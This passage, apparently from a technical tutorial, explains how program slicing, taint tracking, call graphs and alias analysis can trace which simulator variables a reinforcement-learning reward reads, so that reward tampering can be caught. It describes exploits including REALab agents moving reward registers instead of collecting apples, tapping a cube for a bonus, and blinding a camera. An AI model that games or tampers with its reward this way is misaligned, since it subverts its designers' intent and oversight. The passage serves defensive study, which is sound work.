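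A path-based analysis can flag both kinds of fault, since both give the agent a path to the reward. Telling them apart helps in choosing a repair. Correcting the GPS receiver removes the car's exploit, but a more accurate contact counter would not stop the tapping.

Everitt and colleagues also point out that giving the policy and the reward function separate inputs can make matters worse. An agent that blinds a camera it shares with the reward function loses information it needs for the task, but it loses no information by blinding a camera that only the reward function uses. So a designer who keeps a privileged value out of the observation should also check whether the agent can corrupt that value.

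*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world in which the reward itself is within the agent's reach. All feedback must pass through physical objects called registers, whereas an ordinary simulator passes the reward to the learning algorithm through program memory. The main type of register is a pair of blocks, and the number it stores is the difference between their x-positions.

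The agent can push these blocks. To store a reward r, the system places the second block at a distance r from where the first block originally stood. If the agent moves the second block, the next write corrects it. But if it moves the first block back by 3 units, the reward reads as r + 3 on every later step, because the system still measures from the original position when it writes.

The task was to collect small apples worth 1 each and a large apple worth 10 behind a locked door. The researchers compared agents that learned from different kinds of feedback:

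- An agent trained on ordinary rewards went straight to the registers and carried them around, ignoring the apples, because moving the blocks changed the reading by far more than an apple did.
- An agent trained to copy a demonstrator's actions collected apples and left the registers alone, though it scored somewhat lower than the demonstrator.
- An agent that received a score for each possible action collected apples until it came close to a register, and then picked it up.

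These are descriptions of behaviour on one simple task, without measured rates, but they show that the form of the feedback and the choice of sink matter as well as the path. The first agent's reward code only subtracted the previous score from the current one. An analysis that stopped at that code's return value would find nothing wrong, because the blocks intervene afterwards. The sink has to be the number that the learning algorithm uses.

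REALab also lets the code that supplies feedback read privileged state through components called meters, which measure exact simulator values. The agent may not read the meters.

### A step counter, a success flag and an estimate

The agent cannot influence the step counter `env.steps`, so the counter is trusted and needs no endorsement. If the reward changes with time, the designer may want to show the counter to the policy, which is harmless because a real robot also has a clock. However, a counter with the same name would be agent-writable if it paused while the gripper was still or if an action could reset it.

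However, the agent can influence the length of the episode, and therefore Ant's total healthy bonus. The designer therefore also needs to treat the end-of-episode flag as a sink, and to endorse the torso height for use in computing that flag.

A success flag is set by the environment, but it depends on the cube's position, which the agent controls. A rule based on which code wrote the value would accept the flag, so the analysis has to carry the label through the code that sets it. Otherwise a designer could move the test `env.touches >= 3` into the simulator, store the result as `env.success`, and have the reward function read that instead. The read set would then contain only that harmless-looking name, and the tapping exploit would still work.

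A flag based on the right variable can still reward the wrong behavior. Suppose the simulator sets it to true when the cube first comes within 2 cm of the goal and never resets it. The agent can then knock the cube past the goal and collect a bonus on every later step. Endorsing the cube's position was right, but the designer also has to decide whether the flag should stay true after the cube leaves the goal.

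The robot's estimate of the cube's position is the hardest case. The agent can change the estimate by moving the cube, as the task requires, but also by turning the camera or blocking its view. Both change the same variable, so a list of variable names cannot allow one and forbid the other. Everitt and colleagues allow some variation, such as the change in view when the agent turns its head. They count influence as tampering only if it pushes the relationship between the observation and the true state outside its intended range, which someone has to define.

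A conditional endorsement helps. The ball-moving robot's reward, for example, counted progress only during continuous tracking. But the tracking signal came from the same perception system as the progress value, so the agent could influence both. Askarov and Myers warn about this in their embargo example, where the decision to release the data should rest on trusted information. An overhead camera that the robot cannot reach would be a better check, but it would require extra hardware.

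### Who decides what is trusted?

One objection is that labelling requires the same judgement that failed when somebody wrote the reward. A designer who added the touch bonus believed that contact with the cube was worth rewarding, and may well endorse `env.touches` for the same reason. The literature supports this objection. MITRE's report states that its guarantee holds only if people assign the integrity levels properly. Li and colleagues found that none of the labelling schemes they compared would catch a wrong endorsement by someone authorised to make it. Kumar and colleagues write that tampering is hard to define precisely, even where people have clear intuitions about particular cases.

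Part of the labelling, though, is a matter of fact. An engineer can test whether the agent can change a variable by running the simulator twice from the same reset, with the same random draws but different actions, and comparing the variable at the same step. A difference proves that the variable is agent-writable. Identical values do not rule it out, so a cautious engineer would also read the code that sets the variable. In the cube example, `env.goal` would stay the same in every pair of runs, while `env.cube` and `env.touches` would soon differ.

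To endorse a read of `env.touches`, the designer has to say whether the agent may raise this number by any means, any number of times. This is a narrower question than whether the reward is good, so a designer who thinks touching the cube is helpful might still answer no. A colleague can check the answer without reading the rest of the code, and code that rejects undeclared reads also catches variables that nobody considered. The list of endorsements doesn't help if a designer answers yes without thinking, but the written reason makes the mistake easier to find later.

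A reward function can read the right variables and still compute the wrong formula. Li and colleagues describe code that should store a file handle, a number that identifies an open file, and return it later. The code instead returns the handle minus itself, which is always zero, yet it passes every flow check. The cube reward can fail in the same way. Suppose the designer drops the touch bonus and replaces `progress` with `max(0, progress)`, so that the policy never loses reward when the cube moves away. A gripper that repeatedly pushes the cube 2 cm towards the goal and 2 cm back for 100 steps then earns 1.0, twice as much as it would for delivering the cube.

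The new term reads the same variables as the original progress term, so any list that accepts one accepts the other. Li and colleagues suggest adding conditions on the content of data to rules about its flow. A suitable condition here is that moving the cube away and back to the same place must earn zero total reward, which the original term satisfies and the new one does not.

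## How does static analysis trace a reward back to simulator variables?

A checker that rejects undeclared reads first has to find the reads. In the cube example, an engineer can do this by eye, starting at the `return` line and asking where each value came from. Static analysis follows the same procedure on programs too large to check by eye. Here is the body of the cube reward with its lines numbered:

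```python
1  d = dist(env.cube, env.goal)
2  progress = env.last_d - d
3  env.last_d = d
4  bonus = 0
5  if env.touches >= 3:
6      bonus = 1
7  return progress + bonus
```

### Slicing backwards from the return value

*Program Slicing* (Weiser, 1984) turned this procedure into an algorithm. The user names a statement and some variables, here line 7 with `progress` and `bonus`. A slice is what remains after deleting statements without changing the values of those variables at that statement. Weiser proved that no algorithm can always find the shortest slice, so a slicer may keep lines that don't affect those values.

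For each statement, the slicer needs the set of variables the statement uses and the set it changes. The slicer works backwards from line 7 with a list of relevant variables. When a statement changes a relevant variable, the slicer keeps the statement, removes that variable from the list, and then adds the variables the statement uses. It skips other statements.

In the cube reward, the list starts with `progress` and `bonus`. Lines 6 and 4 set `bonus` on different paths, so the slicer keeps both. Line 3 changes `env.last_d`, which is not on the list at that point, so the slicer skips it. Lines 2 and 1 add the previous distance, the cube and the goal. The slice is therefore lines 1, 2, 4, 6 and 7.

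Those five lines would give the bonus on every step, because they leave out the condition that controls line 6. Weiser's algorithm therefore also adds each branch that decides whether a kept statement runs, and everything the branch's condition depends on, repeating this until it finds nothing new. Here it adds line 5, and with it `env.touches`. It omits line 3 because the slice covers only one call. A slice of the whole episode would include line 3, which stores the distance that line 2 reads on the next step.

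Ferrante, Ottenstein and Warren, in *The Program Dependence Graph and Its Use in Optimization*, represent a program as a graph whose nodes are statements and conditions. If one statement sets a value that another uses, a data dependence edge goes from the first to the second. If a condition determines whether a statement runs, a control dependence edge goes from the condition to the statement. In the cube reward, line 7 has data edges from lines 2, 4 and 6, and line 6 has a control edge from line 5. Line 5 has no outgoing data edges because it is a comparison and sets no variable.

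Ferrante and colleagues designed the program dependence graph for compilers, which can use it to find operations that may run in parallel. The graph is also useful for slicing. Once it exists, a slice is everything reachable by following edges backwards, and *The Program Dependence Graph in a Software Development Environment* (Ottenstein and Ottenstein, 1984) reports that this takes linear time.

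### Passing labels forwards until nothing changes

Taint analysis usually works forward, from sources to sinks. One run gives the labels of every variable at every line, so it can check the reward, the observation and the end-of-episode flag.

Song, Zhao and colleagues (2015), in *Finding Tizen security bugs through whole-system static analysis*, describe such an analysis for apps on Tizen, an operating system for Samsung phones and televisions. Each variable in their analysis is either tainted or untainted. Adapted to a reward function, with a set of labels for each variable, the algorithm has four steps:

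1. At the start of the function, give each simulator variable a set that contains its own label. Give every other variable an empty set.
2. At each assignment, replace the set of the variable on the left with the union of the sets on the right. Constants have empty sets.
3. Where two paths through the code meet, give each variable the union of its sets from both paths.
4. Feed the sets at the end of a loop back to its start, and repeat until a full pass adds no label.

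For an assignment to x at statement n, the second and third steps are

$$L^{\text{out}}_n(x) = \bigcup_{y \in \text{REF}(n)} L^{\text{in}}_n(y), \qquad L^{\text{in}}_n(v) = \bigcup_{p \to n} L^{\text{out}}_p(v)$$

where REF(n) is the set of variables that the statement uses, and p ranges over the statements that can run immediately before n. Every variable other than x keeps its labels. The repetition must end, because the sets at each line only grow from one pass to the next and the number of labels is finite. The cube function has seven variables and four labels, so the sets at any one line can gain at most 28 labels in total.

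The table shows the first pass over the cube reward, following data edges only.

| Line | Statement | Labels it assigns |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `d = dist(env.cube, env.goal)` | `d`: cube, goal |
| 2 | `progress = env.last_d - d` | `progress`: last_d, cube, goal |
| 3 | `env.last_d = d` | `env.last_d`: cube, goal |
| 4 | `bonus = 0` | `bonus`: none |
| 5 | `if env.touches >= 3` | Assigns nothing |
| 6 | `bonus = 1` | `bonus`: none |
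| 7 | `return progress + bonus` | Result: last_d, cube, goal |

Two paths reach line 7, and `bonus` has an empty label set on both. The union of these sets is empty, so the result lacks the label of `env.touches`.

The training loop calls the function again on the next step, so the analysis carries the labels of `env.last_d` back to line 1. The second pass starts with three labels on `env.last_d` instead of one, but the result still has the same three labels, so the analysis stops.

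One pass is not always enough. Suppose the designer replaces the touch bonus with a small payment for the previous step's count:

```python
bonus = 0.01 * env.prev_touches
env.prev_touches = env.touches
```

After one pass, the result carries the label of `env.prev_touches` but not of `env.touches`. The second pass adds `env.touches`, because the reward function has by then stored the count in `env.prev_touches`. An analysis of only one call would list `env.prev_touches`, which the reward function itself writes, and miss `env.touches`, the counter it is copied from.

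CodeQL, GitHub's code-analysis tool, offers both ordinary data flow analysis and taint tracking. Ordinary data flow analysis follows a value only while it stays the same, while taint tracking also follows values computed from it. After `y = x + 1`, only taint tracking follows x into y. Reward functions consist mostly of arithmetic, so ordinary data flow analysis would lose the cube's position at the first subtraction.

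### Function calls and object fields

Line 1 calls `dist`, and a real reward function may call dozens of other functions. Most tools compute a summary of each function once and reuse it at every call instead of analyzing the function's body again. In the summary of `dist`, the result carries the labels of both arguments. The summary of Isaac Lab's `action_rate_l2` also has to list the variables it reads through `env`.

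Pysa, Meta's taint analyser for Python, summarises each function by recording whether it returns data from a source, whether it passes an argument's taint to its result and whether an argument reaches a sink. At each call it combines these facts, and it reports a problem if a source connects to a sink. A reward function's summary must also record what the function writes. For example, the cube reward's summary would be incomplete without the assignment to `env.last_d`.

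A summary must also keep calls separate. Suppose a logging routine calls `dist(env.gripper, env.cup)`. If the analysis pools the arguments of all calls to `dist`, it gives the cube reward the labels of the gripper and the cup, neither of which that reward reads. In *Interprocedural Slicing Using Dependence Graphs*, Horwitz, Reps and Binkley say the main difficulty of slicing across functions is accounting for the calling context. Their graph includes extra edges for the indirect dependences a call creates, so the slicer can move past one call to `dist` without mixing in the arguments of another.

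Almost everything a reward function reads belongs to one object, `env`, so if the analysis keeps one set of labels for the whole object, every reward function appears to depend on every variable in the simulator. A field-sensitive analysis keeps separate sets for `env.cube` and `env.touches`. Semgrep's *Advanced taint analysis techniques* describes basic support for this in the company's tool, which searches code for patterns. The tool can mark `x.a.b` as tainted while leaving `x.a` clean, but it attaches taint to variable names instead of objects in memory, so a second name for the same object can hide a read. Pysa lets the user attach a source to a single key of a dictionary, which would suit `info["is_grasped"]` in ManiSkill's cube task.

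Simulators also pack many quantities into one array. MuJoCo's position array holds both the torso's coordinates and the joint angles. Semgrep's paid version can track array elements separately when the code indexes them with a constant number or string, such as `a[42]`. An analysis without this ability would report that a reward that reads only the torso's height also depends on every joint angle.

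### Going back through the simulator's step function

So far the analysis stops at `env.touches`. To learn that the agent can change this counter, it has to continue into the code that sets it, with a new label on the agent's action. A simplified step function for the cube task might look like this:

```python
def step(env, action):
    env.arm.set_targets(action)
    env.physics.advance(0.05)
    env.touches += env.physics.new_contacts("gripper", "cube")
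    return observe(env), reward(env)
```

The `advance` call moves the arm and the cube and updates `env.cube`. In most simulators it runs compiled C or C++ code, or code on a graphics processor, so a tool that analyses Python can analyse the call but not the function's body, and has to assume what effects the function has.

When a call's code is unavailable, Weiser assumes the worst case, that the call reads and changes every variable outside it. Pysa instead assumes that an unknown function passes taint from its arguments to its return value, and Semgrep makes the same assumption by default. Pysa also treats C and C++ functions this way. The table shows which variables would carry the action's label after one step under each rule.

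| Assumption about the compiled calls | `env.cube` | `env.touches` | `env.goal` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels pass only from arguments to results | No | No | No |
| Each call may read and change everything | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A hand-written model | Yes | Yes | No |

The first rule works well for a function like `dist`, but it misses every influence here. `advance` takes a number of seconds and returns nothing, and the action reaches the cube through memory inside the physics engine. An engineer who trusted this result would conclude that the agent cannot affect its reward. The worst-case rule misses nothing, but it wrongly reports that the agent can move the goal.

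A hand-written model states what each compiled function reads and writes:

| Function | Reads | Writes |
|---|---|---|
| `set_targets(action)` | The action | The motor targets |
| `advance(dt)` | Motor targets, positions, velocities | Positions, velocities, contact forces |
| `new_contacts(a, b)` | Positions, earlier contacts | Its return value |

With this model, the action's label passes to the motor targets, then to the positions, and then to the cube and the contact count. The goal never receives the label because no function in the table writes to it. The analysis has to treat all positions as a single group unless the engineer can show that two bodies never affect each other, since the gripper can push one object into another.

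Tools differ in how easily they accept such a model. Pysa reads models from separate files, in a syntax like Python's type annotations. Semgrep has custom propagators, which are patterns that match a piece of code and specify which part passes taint to which other part. A propagator works for `set_targets(action)` but not for `advance(0.05)`, which mentions neither the action nor the cube that the pattern would need to connect. Song and colleagues faced the same problem with Tizen's system libraries. They wrote rules describing the libraries' entry points and callbacks to avoid analysing the libraries along with every app.

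The engineer now also has to trust the model. Comparing two simulator runs with different actions can expose a missing entry. For example, if the goal's position differs between the runs but the table has no entry for it, the table is wrong. An unnecessary entry is harder to notice. After MuJoCo 2.0 left Ant's contact forces at zero, an analysis using a model written for version 1.5 would still have reported that the agent could influence them.

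### When a configuration file chooses the reward terms

An analysis can only follow a call if it knows which function the code is calling. In Python, the program may work this out as it runs. LeggedGym-Ex's *Developing Custom Reward Functions* documents a framework for training legged robots that finds its reward terms by name. The configuration contains a list of names and weights, such as `torques = -0.0001`. At start-up, the framework removes the names with zero weight, puts `_reward_` in front of each remaining name and looks up the method with the resulting name. On every step it calls all the methods it found and adds up their weighted results. Stripped down, the mechanism is:

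```python
total = 0
for name, scale in self.reward_scales.items():
    method = getattr(self, "_reward_" + name)
    total += scale * method()
```

Python's `getattr` returns the attribute whose name is in a string. A text search for `_reward_torques` finds the method's definition but no call to it. An analysis that cannot resolve the call finds no path from the robot's torques to the reward. The rule that unknown functions pass on the taint of their arguments does not help, because `method()` has no arguments.

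The framework stores the methods in a list before calling them, which adds another obstacle. *PyCG* (Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2021) builds call graphs for Python, in which an edge from one function to another means that the first may call the second, but it ignores the effects of `getattr`. *JARVIS* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) improves on PyCG but misses functions stored in lists.

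One solution is to read the configuration first and replace the loop with direct calls:

```python
total = (scales["tracking_lin_vel"] * self._reward_tracking_lin_vel()
         + scales["torques"] * self._reward_torques())
```

An ordinary analysis can follow these calls, but the result holds for only one configuration. Setting the weight of `torques` to 0 removes the robot's torques from the read set without any change to the reward code. To cover every configuration, the analysis can assume that the loop may call any method whose name starts with `_reward_`. The analysis then misses nothing if it also includes methods that subclasses add, but it lists many variables that a given training run never uses.

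Following the calls also reveals writes that are not in the configuration. The term `feet_air_time` rewards the robot for long steps and keeps its own timer for each foot. Every call adds one time step to the timer and resets it if the foot is on the ground. The guide also suggests a debugging routine, run every 100 steps, that calls every reward term again to print its value. If a foot is in the air, this second call adds a time step that never happened, so the robot gets a slightly larger reward when the foot lands. The cube reward has the same problem, and a summary that lists writes would reveal both problems.

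### How many calls do the tools find?

A call graph's precision is the share of its calls that are real, and its recall is the share of real calls that it includes. For a reward function, low precision adds variables to check, and low recall leaves some variables out. Salis and colleagues compared PyCG's output with call graphs they built by hand for five popular packages, and found a precision of about 99% and a recall of about 70%.

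A reward function often reaches the simulator through a chain of calls, and recall matters more for a chain than for a single call. If a tool finds each call with a probability of 70%, independently of the others, it finds all three calls in a three-call chain only 34% of the time. When Huang and colleagues tested chains that run from an application into its libraries, both measures fell sharply.

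| Comparison | Tool | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five packages, calls listed by hand (Salis and colleagues) | PyCG | 99% | 70% |
| Six applications, chains of calls into libraries (Huang and colleagues) | PyCG | 19% | 48% |
| Six applications, chains of calls into libraries (Huang and colleagues) | JARVIS | 35% | 60% |

Other tests give a similar range. *NoCFG* (2021) reports 90% precision and 89% recall for its own tool on five Python projects, measured against the calls made during the projects' tests. It attributes the missing calls to code that looks functions up by name. *CPyGraph* (2026) and PyCG each found every call in 103 of PyCG's 112 very small test programs. Results on small programs are a poor guide to results on large ones, though. *DyPyBench* (2024) found that PyCG's graphs contained only 49% of the calls that real projects made while running.

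Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, measured how missing calls affect the conclusions people draw from a call graph. They used Joern, another analysis tool, to find functions that appeared unreachable in two Python programs. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, the graph showed no path to 123 of 134 functions, yet 113 of those ran when the researchers used the program. In Sublist3r, 19 of 24 such functions ran. Adding four missing calls to asciinema's graph made 50 of the 113 functions reachable.

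Many of the missing calls do not look like calls. Some come from `with` blocks, and others from properties, which are functions that Python runs when code reads an attribute. Simulator objects can use properties too. If `env.cube` were a property that computed the position from the physics engine's memory, the reward function would run that code by reading `env.cube`, without any call brackets.

Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski also tried a rule that changes "not reachable" to "unknown" when the graph looks incomplete around a function. It corrected 62 of the 113 wrong answers in asciinema and 15 of the 19 in Sublist3r, but none of the five that concerned security findings. Along with the read set, a reward checker could at least print every call it failed to resolve. For LeggedGym-Ex, it would then print an empty read set with a warning about the line that calls the reward terms.

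*Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (2026) makes the same case for Java. In its example, a program builds a class name at runtime, and the analysis framework OPAL omits the resulting call without warning. The paper's tool, CGRizz, uses AI agents to explain why a call is missing. With that explanation, a user could switch tools or rewrite the code, and a developer would know which part of the framework to fix. An agent could similarly propose missing calls in reward code or draft the model of the physics engine. Its proposals would need the same test as a hand-written model, and passing it would not prove them complete.

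### Setting up existing tools for reward code

None of these security tools comes with rules for simulators, so the engineer has to declare the simulator variables as sources and the return value as the sink. In CodeQL, the engineer does this by writing a query. CodeQL's *Analyzing data flow in Python* covers libraries for data flow within one function, data flow across the whole program, and taint tracking. Pysa uses model files instead. According to Pysa's *General Tips*, if any subclass's version of a method returns tainted data, Pysa also treats a call through the parent class as tainted. This suits environments that override a method of a general robot class.

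Semgrep's free edition analyses one function at a time. In ManiSkill's cube task it would find the read of `info["is_grasped"]`, but it would not follow the grasp test into the robot's class. Some common options for reducing false alarms would also make it miss reward inputs. For example, `taint_assume_safe_numbers` makes Semgrep treat all numbers as untainted. That makes sense when looking for malicious text in database commands, but almost every value in a reward function is a number. The option is off by default, but a company's shared configuration may well turn it on.

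The tools find flows, but people decide whether to accept them. Song and colleagues ran their analysis on 30 sample apps and found one privacy leak, in an app that sent the user's profile picture to another device over Bluetooth. They note that an analyst might well consider this the app's expected behaviour. The flow of the cube's position into the reward is a similar case, and an endorsement records the decision to accept it.

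### Reading dependences off a traced computation

Some numerical libraries can produce a dependence graph without analysing the program's text. JAX, Google's library for array computing, runs a function once with placeholders in place of its inputs and records every array operation. JAX calls the resulting list a jaxpr. PyTorch has a similar tool, torch.fx. If the designer rewrites the cube reward so that its four variables are inputs and the branch is a JAX selection, the trace looks roughly like this:

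```text
inputs:  cube, goal, last_d, touches
a = subtract(cube, goal)
b = norm(a)
c = subtract(last_d, b)
e = greater_or_equal(touches, 3)
f = select(e, 1, 0)
g = add(c, f)
outputs: g (reward), b (new last_d)
```

Walking back from `g` leads to `f`, then `e`, then `touches`. The walk uses only data edges, but this time it finds the counter because `select` takes the comparison's result as an ordinary input. Designers must write such branches this way in JAX, since an ordinary Python `if` on a traced value raises an error. Tracing would also handle the lookup by name in LeggedGym-Ex, because it runs the loop and the `getattr` calls, so the recorded operations come from exactly the terms that the configuration selects.

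However, tracing follows only the values that enter the function as inputs. Suppose `env.touches` is a plain Python number stored on the environment object, and it is 0 during tracing. Python then compares 0 with 3 and skips the bonus, and the counter never appears in the trace. In JAX, the compiled reward would keep omitting the bonus for the rest of training, so the graph at least matches the reward that the policy receives. In PyTorch, an engineer may trace the function only for the analysis and keep training with the original, in which case the graph would omit a bonus that the policy can earn.

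A trace also covers only the configuration it was made with. A trace of Isaac Lab's `base_height_l2` without a ray sensor does not include the sensor, so the engineer needs a new trace for each configuration. Tracing does not record writes to ordinary Python objects, such as `env.last_d = d`, so the example above returns the new distance as a second output.

Tracing can do without a model of the physics engine if the engine is built from traceable operations, as MJX, the JAX version of MuJoCo, is. A single trace can then run from the action through the physics to the reward. But the physics solver works on large arrays that hold the positions and velocities of all the bodies together, so tracing back through it will usually connect every body to every motor, even when the gripper is nowhere near the cube.

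## How do shared simulator objects hide what a reward reads?

Label propagation treats each name in the code as a separate variable, but different names in simulator code often refer to the same memory. A physics engine keeps its state in a few large blocks of memory, and the Python code around it holds many names for parts of those blocks. A second name for the same piece of memory is an alias. If a reward function reads through an alias, label propagation can miss real dependences and report false ones.

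### A saved position that changes after the next step

MuJoCo runs in C, and its Python classes give direct access to the engine's memory. MuJoCo's *Python* guide explains that, to save time, these classes do not copy the data, so the function that advances the physics, `mj_step`, changes the values in place. If a program saves `qpos_slice = data.qpos[3:8]`, the next call to `mj_step` changes the numbers in `qpos_slice`. Similarly, a loop that logs a body's position by appending it to a list at every step produces identical entries, all showing the latest position, unless the programmer adds `.copy()`.

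Here is a reward for forward movement that makes this mistake:

```python
before = data.qpos[0:2]
mujoco.mj_step(model, data)
after = data.qpos[0:2]
reward = (after[0] - before[0]) / 0.01
```

Both names refer to the same two numbers, so the reward is 0 whether the robot runs or stands still. Writing `data.qpos[0:2].copy()` on the first line fixes this. Saving only `data.qpos[0]` also works, because NumPy returns a single element as a separate number.

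When `before` and `after` refer to the same simulator object, their difference is always zero, so the reward is constant. An analysis that treats them as separate variables still reports that the reward depends on the positions before and after the step. That report looks right because a movement reward should read exactly those two positions. An analysis that recognised the alias would drop the old position from its report but keep the current one, since the usual rule gives a difference the labels of both its inputs. An engineer would find the fault sooner by moving the robot and printing the reward.

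The cube reward avoids the problem because `env.last_d` stores a distance, which is a plain number. Suppose the designer stores the cube's position instead, both at reset and on every call:

```python
progress = dist(env.last_cube, env.goal) - dist(env.cube, env.goal)
env.last_cube = env.cube
```

If `env.cube` gives direct access to the engine's memory, the progress term is always 0. Delivering the cube without tapping then earns nothing. Three taps earn 98 whether or not a delivery follows, so moving the cube no longer increases the reward.

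Aliases can also hide a read, which is more dangerous. Suppose the simulator keeps its counters in one array, with the touch count as element 2, and the start-up code makes `env.grip_info` an alias for that element with `env.grip_info = env.counters[2:3]`. The reward pays the bonus when `env.grip_info[0]` reaches 3. A name-based analysis finds only one assignment to `env.grip_info`, at start-up, so it reports that the agent cannot influence the value, but the three-tap exploit still works.

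### Views and copies

A NumPy array has two parts: a buffer that holds the numbers, and metadata that describes how to read them. A view is a new set of metadata for an existing buffer, whereas a copy duplicates both parts. NumPy's *Copies and views* sets out which operations produce which:

| Expression | Result | Does a later change to `x` affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| `x[1:3]` | View | Yes |
| `x[[1, 2]]` | Copy | No |
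| `x.reshape(3, 3)` | View where possible, otherwise a copy | Depends on the layout of `x` in memory |
| `x.flatten()` | Copy | No |

The first two expressions select the same elements, so a reward that uses either one gives the same result until the simulator changes `x`. An analysis therefore has to distinguish a range from a list of indices. For `reshape`, it also has to track what earlier code did to `x`, because that determines whether the result is a view or a copy. At runtime, a programmer can check the array's `base` attribute, which is `None` for a copy and refers to the original array for a view.

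Slicing also creates a new Python object, so `x[1:3] is x` returns False even though the two share memory. An analysis that checks only whether two names refer to the same Python object will treat a view as independent data. To avoid this, the analysis has to track buffers separately from the objects that refer to them.

PyTorch, the library used for most GPU training code, works the same way. According to PyTorch's *Tensor Views*, most operations, such as addition, return a tensor (PyTorch's word for an array) with its own data, but view operations return a tensor that shares the original's data.

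Simulators that run on a graphics card use views heavily, because one tensor holds the state of thousands of robots. The Ant task in Rofunc, a robot-learning package, runs on Nvidia's Isaac Gym simulator. Its set-up code wraps the simulator's joint memory in a PyTorch tensor and takes two slices of it, roughly like this:

```python
state = wrap_tensor(joint_memory)
dof_pos = state.view(num_envs, num_dof, 2)[..., 0]
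dof_vel = state.view(num_envs, num_dof, 2)[..., 1]
```

The program calls `refresh_dof_state_tensor(sim)` to load the latest values. This changes both slices without naming either, so a name-based analysis finds no write to `dof_pos` after set-up and treats the joint angles as constants. The same code saves each robot's initial state with `.clone()`, PyTorch's copy function, and then sets the saved velocities to zero. Without `.clone()`, that last step would also zero the velocities in the live state.

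### Which names may share memory?

Points-to analysis computes the set of memory locations that each name in a program may refer to. *Advanced Interprocedural Analysis* (Le Goues, 2020) explains the two standard methods, Andersen's and Steensgaard's.

Andersen's method turns each assignment into a constraint. After `a = b`, the name `a` may refer to anything that `b` may refer to:

$$\text{pts}(a) \supseteq \text{pts}(b)$$

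The analysis adds locations to the sets until every constraint holds. It ignores the order of the statements.

Steensgaard's method stores only one location for each name. If a name could refer to two locations, the method merges them into one, and every other name that referred to either of them now refers to the merged location. The difference matters in code like this, where `shown` is the array that a debugging display draws on the screen:

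```python
a = env.cube_pos
b = env.contact_counts
shown = a
if env.debug:
    shown = b
return -dist(a, env.goal_pos)
```

| Name | Andersen | Steensgaard |
|---|---|---|
| `a` | `cube_pos` | `cube_pos` or `contact_counts` |
| `b` | `contact_counts` | `cube_pos` or `contact_counts` |
| `shown` | `cube_pos` or `contact_counts` | `cube_pos` or `contact_counts` |

The reward reads `a`, so under Steensgaard's method it appears to read the contact counts. This false alarm comes entirely from the display code.

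Steensgaard's method is faster than Andersen's because its running time grows almost in proportion to the size of the program. In 1996 it could handle Microsoft Word, which had a million lines. Andersen's method can take time proportional to the cube of the program's size, although Le Goues reports that the growth is closer to quadratic in practice. Computers are now fast enough to run it on most reward code. *CONCURDEP* (2026), which looks for concurrency bugs in CPython, the standard Python interpreter, ran Andersen's method on the whole interpreter in 27 seconds with 771 MiB of memory. A version that also followed the order of the statements hit its 48 GiB memory limit without producing a result. The researchers did not measure accuracy.

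No method can be exact for every program. Landi proved in 1992 that no algorithm can always decide whether two names may refer to the same memory in programs with branches, loops, dynamic memory and recursive data structures. *The Undecidability of Aliasing* (1994) gives simpler proofs of this and of a stronger result about whether two names *must* refer to the same memory. If two names can share memory, a search through the program's paths will eventually find a path on which they do, but no procedure can eventually confirm all the cases in which they always share memory without also confirming some false ones.

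Python makes shared objects harder to trace. *PoTo* (Rak-amnouykit, Milanova and colleagues, 2025) presents the first Andersen-style analysis for Python, tested on packages of up to 285,515 lines. Much library code is in C, which the tool cannot analyse, so it runs library calls in the Python interpreter where it can and uses the actual results. The researchers acknowledge that the analysis is unsound. It gives only a default treatment to some features, including slices and updates such as `+=`, which are common in reward code. If `x` is an ordinary number, `x += 1` creates a new value, but if `x` is an array, it changes the existing memory and therefore every alias of `x`.

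*PIP* (Krogstie, Själander and colleagues, 2025) analyses C programs with missing parts, using a rule that is also useful for the compiled physics engine. A memory location escapes if the missing code could access it, for example because the program passes a pointer to it in a call. The missing code may write to any escaped location, but to no others. On 3,659 C files, the analysis produced 40% fewer "may alias" answers than the LLVM compiler's basic alias analysis alone.

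In the cube example, the engine holds the cube's position, so a call to `advance` may change it. `env.last_d` is a Python number that the engine never receives, so the engine can't change it. If the designer stored the goal as a body in the simulation, the analysis has to assume that the engine may move it, but the engine can't move a goal stored as a separate Python array. The worst-case rule would report in both cases that the engine can move the goal.

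### Strong and weak updates

The propagation algorithm for the cube reward replaced a variable's labels at each assignment. This is a strong update, and it is valid only if the analysis can identify exactly which memory the statement overwrites. Otherwise the analysis has to add the new labels to the old ones, which is a weak update. Lund University's lecture slides describe a weak update as one that only adds options and a strong update as one that can also remove them.

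Suppose a reward function alternates between two scratch buffers, both of which still hold contact counts from an earlier calculation:

```python
buf = env.scratch_a if env.steps % 2 == 0 else env.scratch_b
buf[:] = env.goal_pos
return -dist(env.cube_pos, buf)
```

The function overwrites `buf` before reading it, so the reward doesn't depend on the contact counts. But the analysis can't determine which of the two buffers `buf` refers to, so it leaves the contact counts' label on both and reports a false dependence. Clearing the label from both would be worse, because one buffer still holds the counts and the analysis would miss a later read of them.

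A strong update can be wrong even if a name has only one possible location, because points-to analyses usually represent all the arrays created by one line of code as a single location. If a simulator creates each body's position array in a loop, the arrays for the cube, the goal and the table legs share that location. A write to one of them has to be a weak update, and a reward that reads the cube's position appears to read every body's position.

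Simulators that run many robots at once cause weak updates in a similar way. When some robots fall, the reset code overwrites only their rows of the state tensor, and the other rows keep their values and labels.

### One label for a whole state tensor

One set of labels for a whole state tensor is too coarse for the same reason as one set for all of `env`. Isaac Gym's root-state tensor holds 13 numbers for each robot's body: three for position, four for orientation, three for linear velocity and three for angular velocity. A penalty for a low torso reads only the height, but with shared labels it appears to depend on all 13.

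Labeling each slice separately fixes this, but it requires a test for whether two slices overlap. Rofunc's joint tensor alternates positions and velocities. For a robot with 12 joints, `dof_pos` covers elements 0, 2, 4, …, 22 and `dof_vel` covers elements 1, 3, 5, …, 23. An analysis that records only where each slice starts and ends would compare 0 to 22 with 1 to 23 and wrongly report an overlap.

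An analysis that also records the step between elements can do better. Suppose one slice starts at element a with step s, and another starts at b with step t. They share an element only if there are whole numbers i and j such that

$$a + s\,i = b + t\,j$$

which is possible only if the greatest common divisor of s and t divides b − a. Here both steps are 2 and the starting points differ by 1. Since 2 does not divide 1, the slices never meet, and a reward that reads joint positions doesn't read joint velocities.

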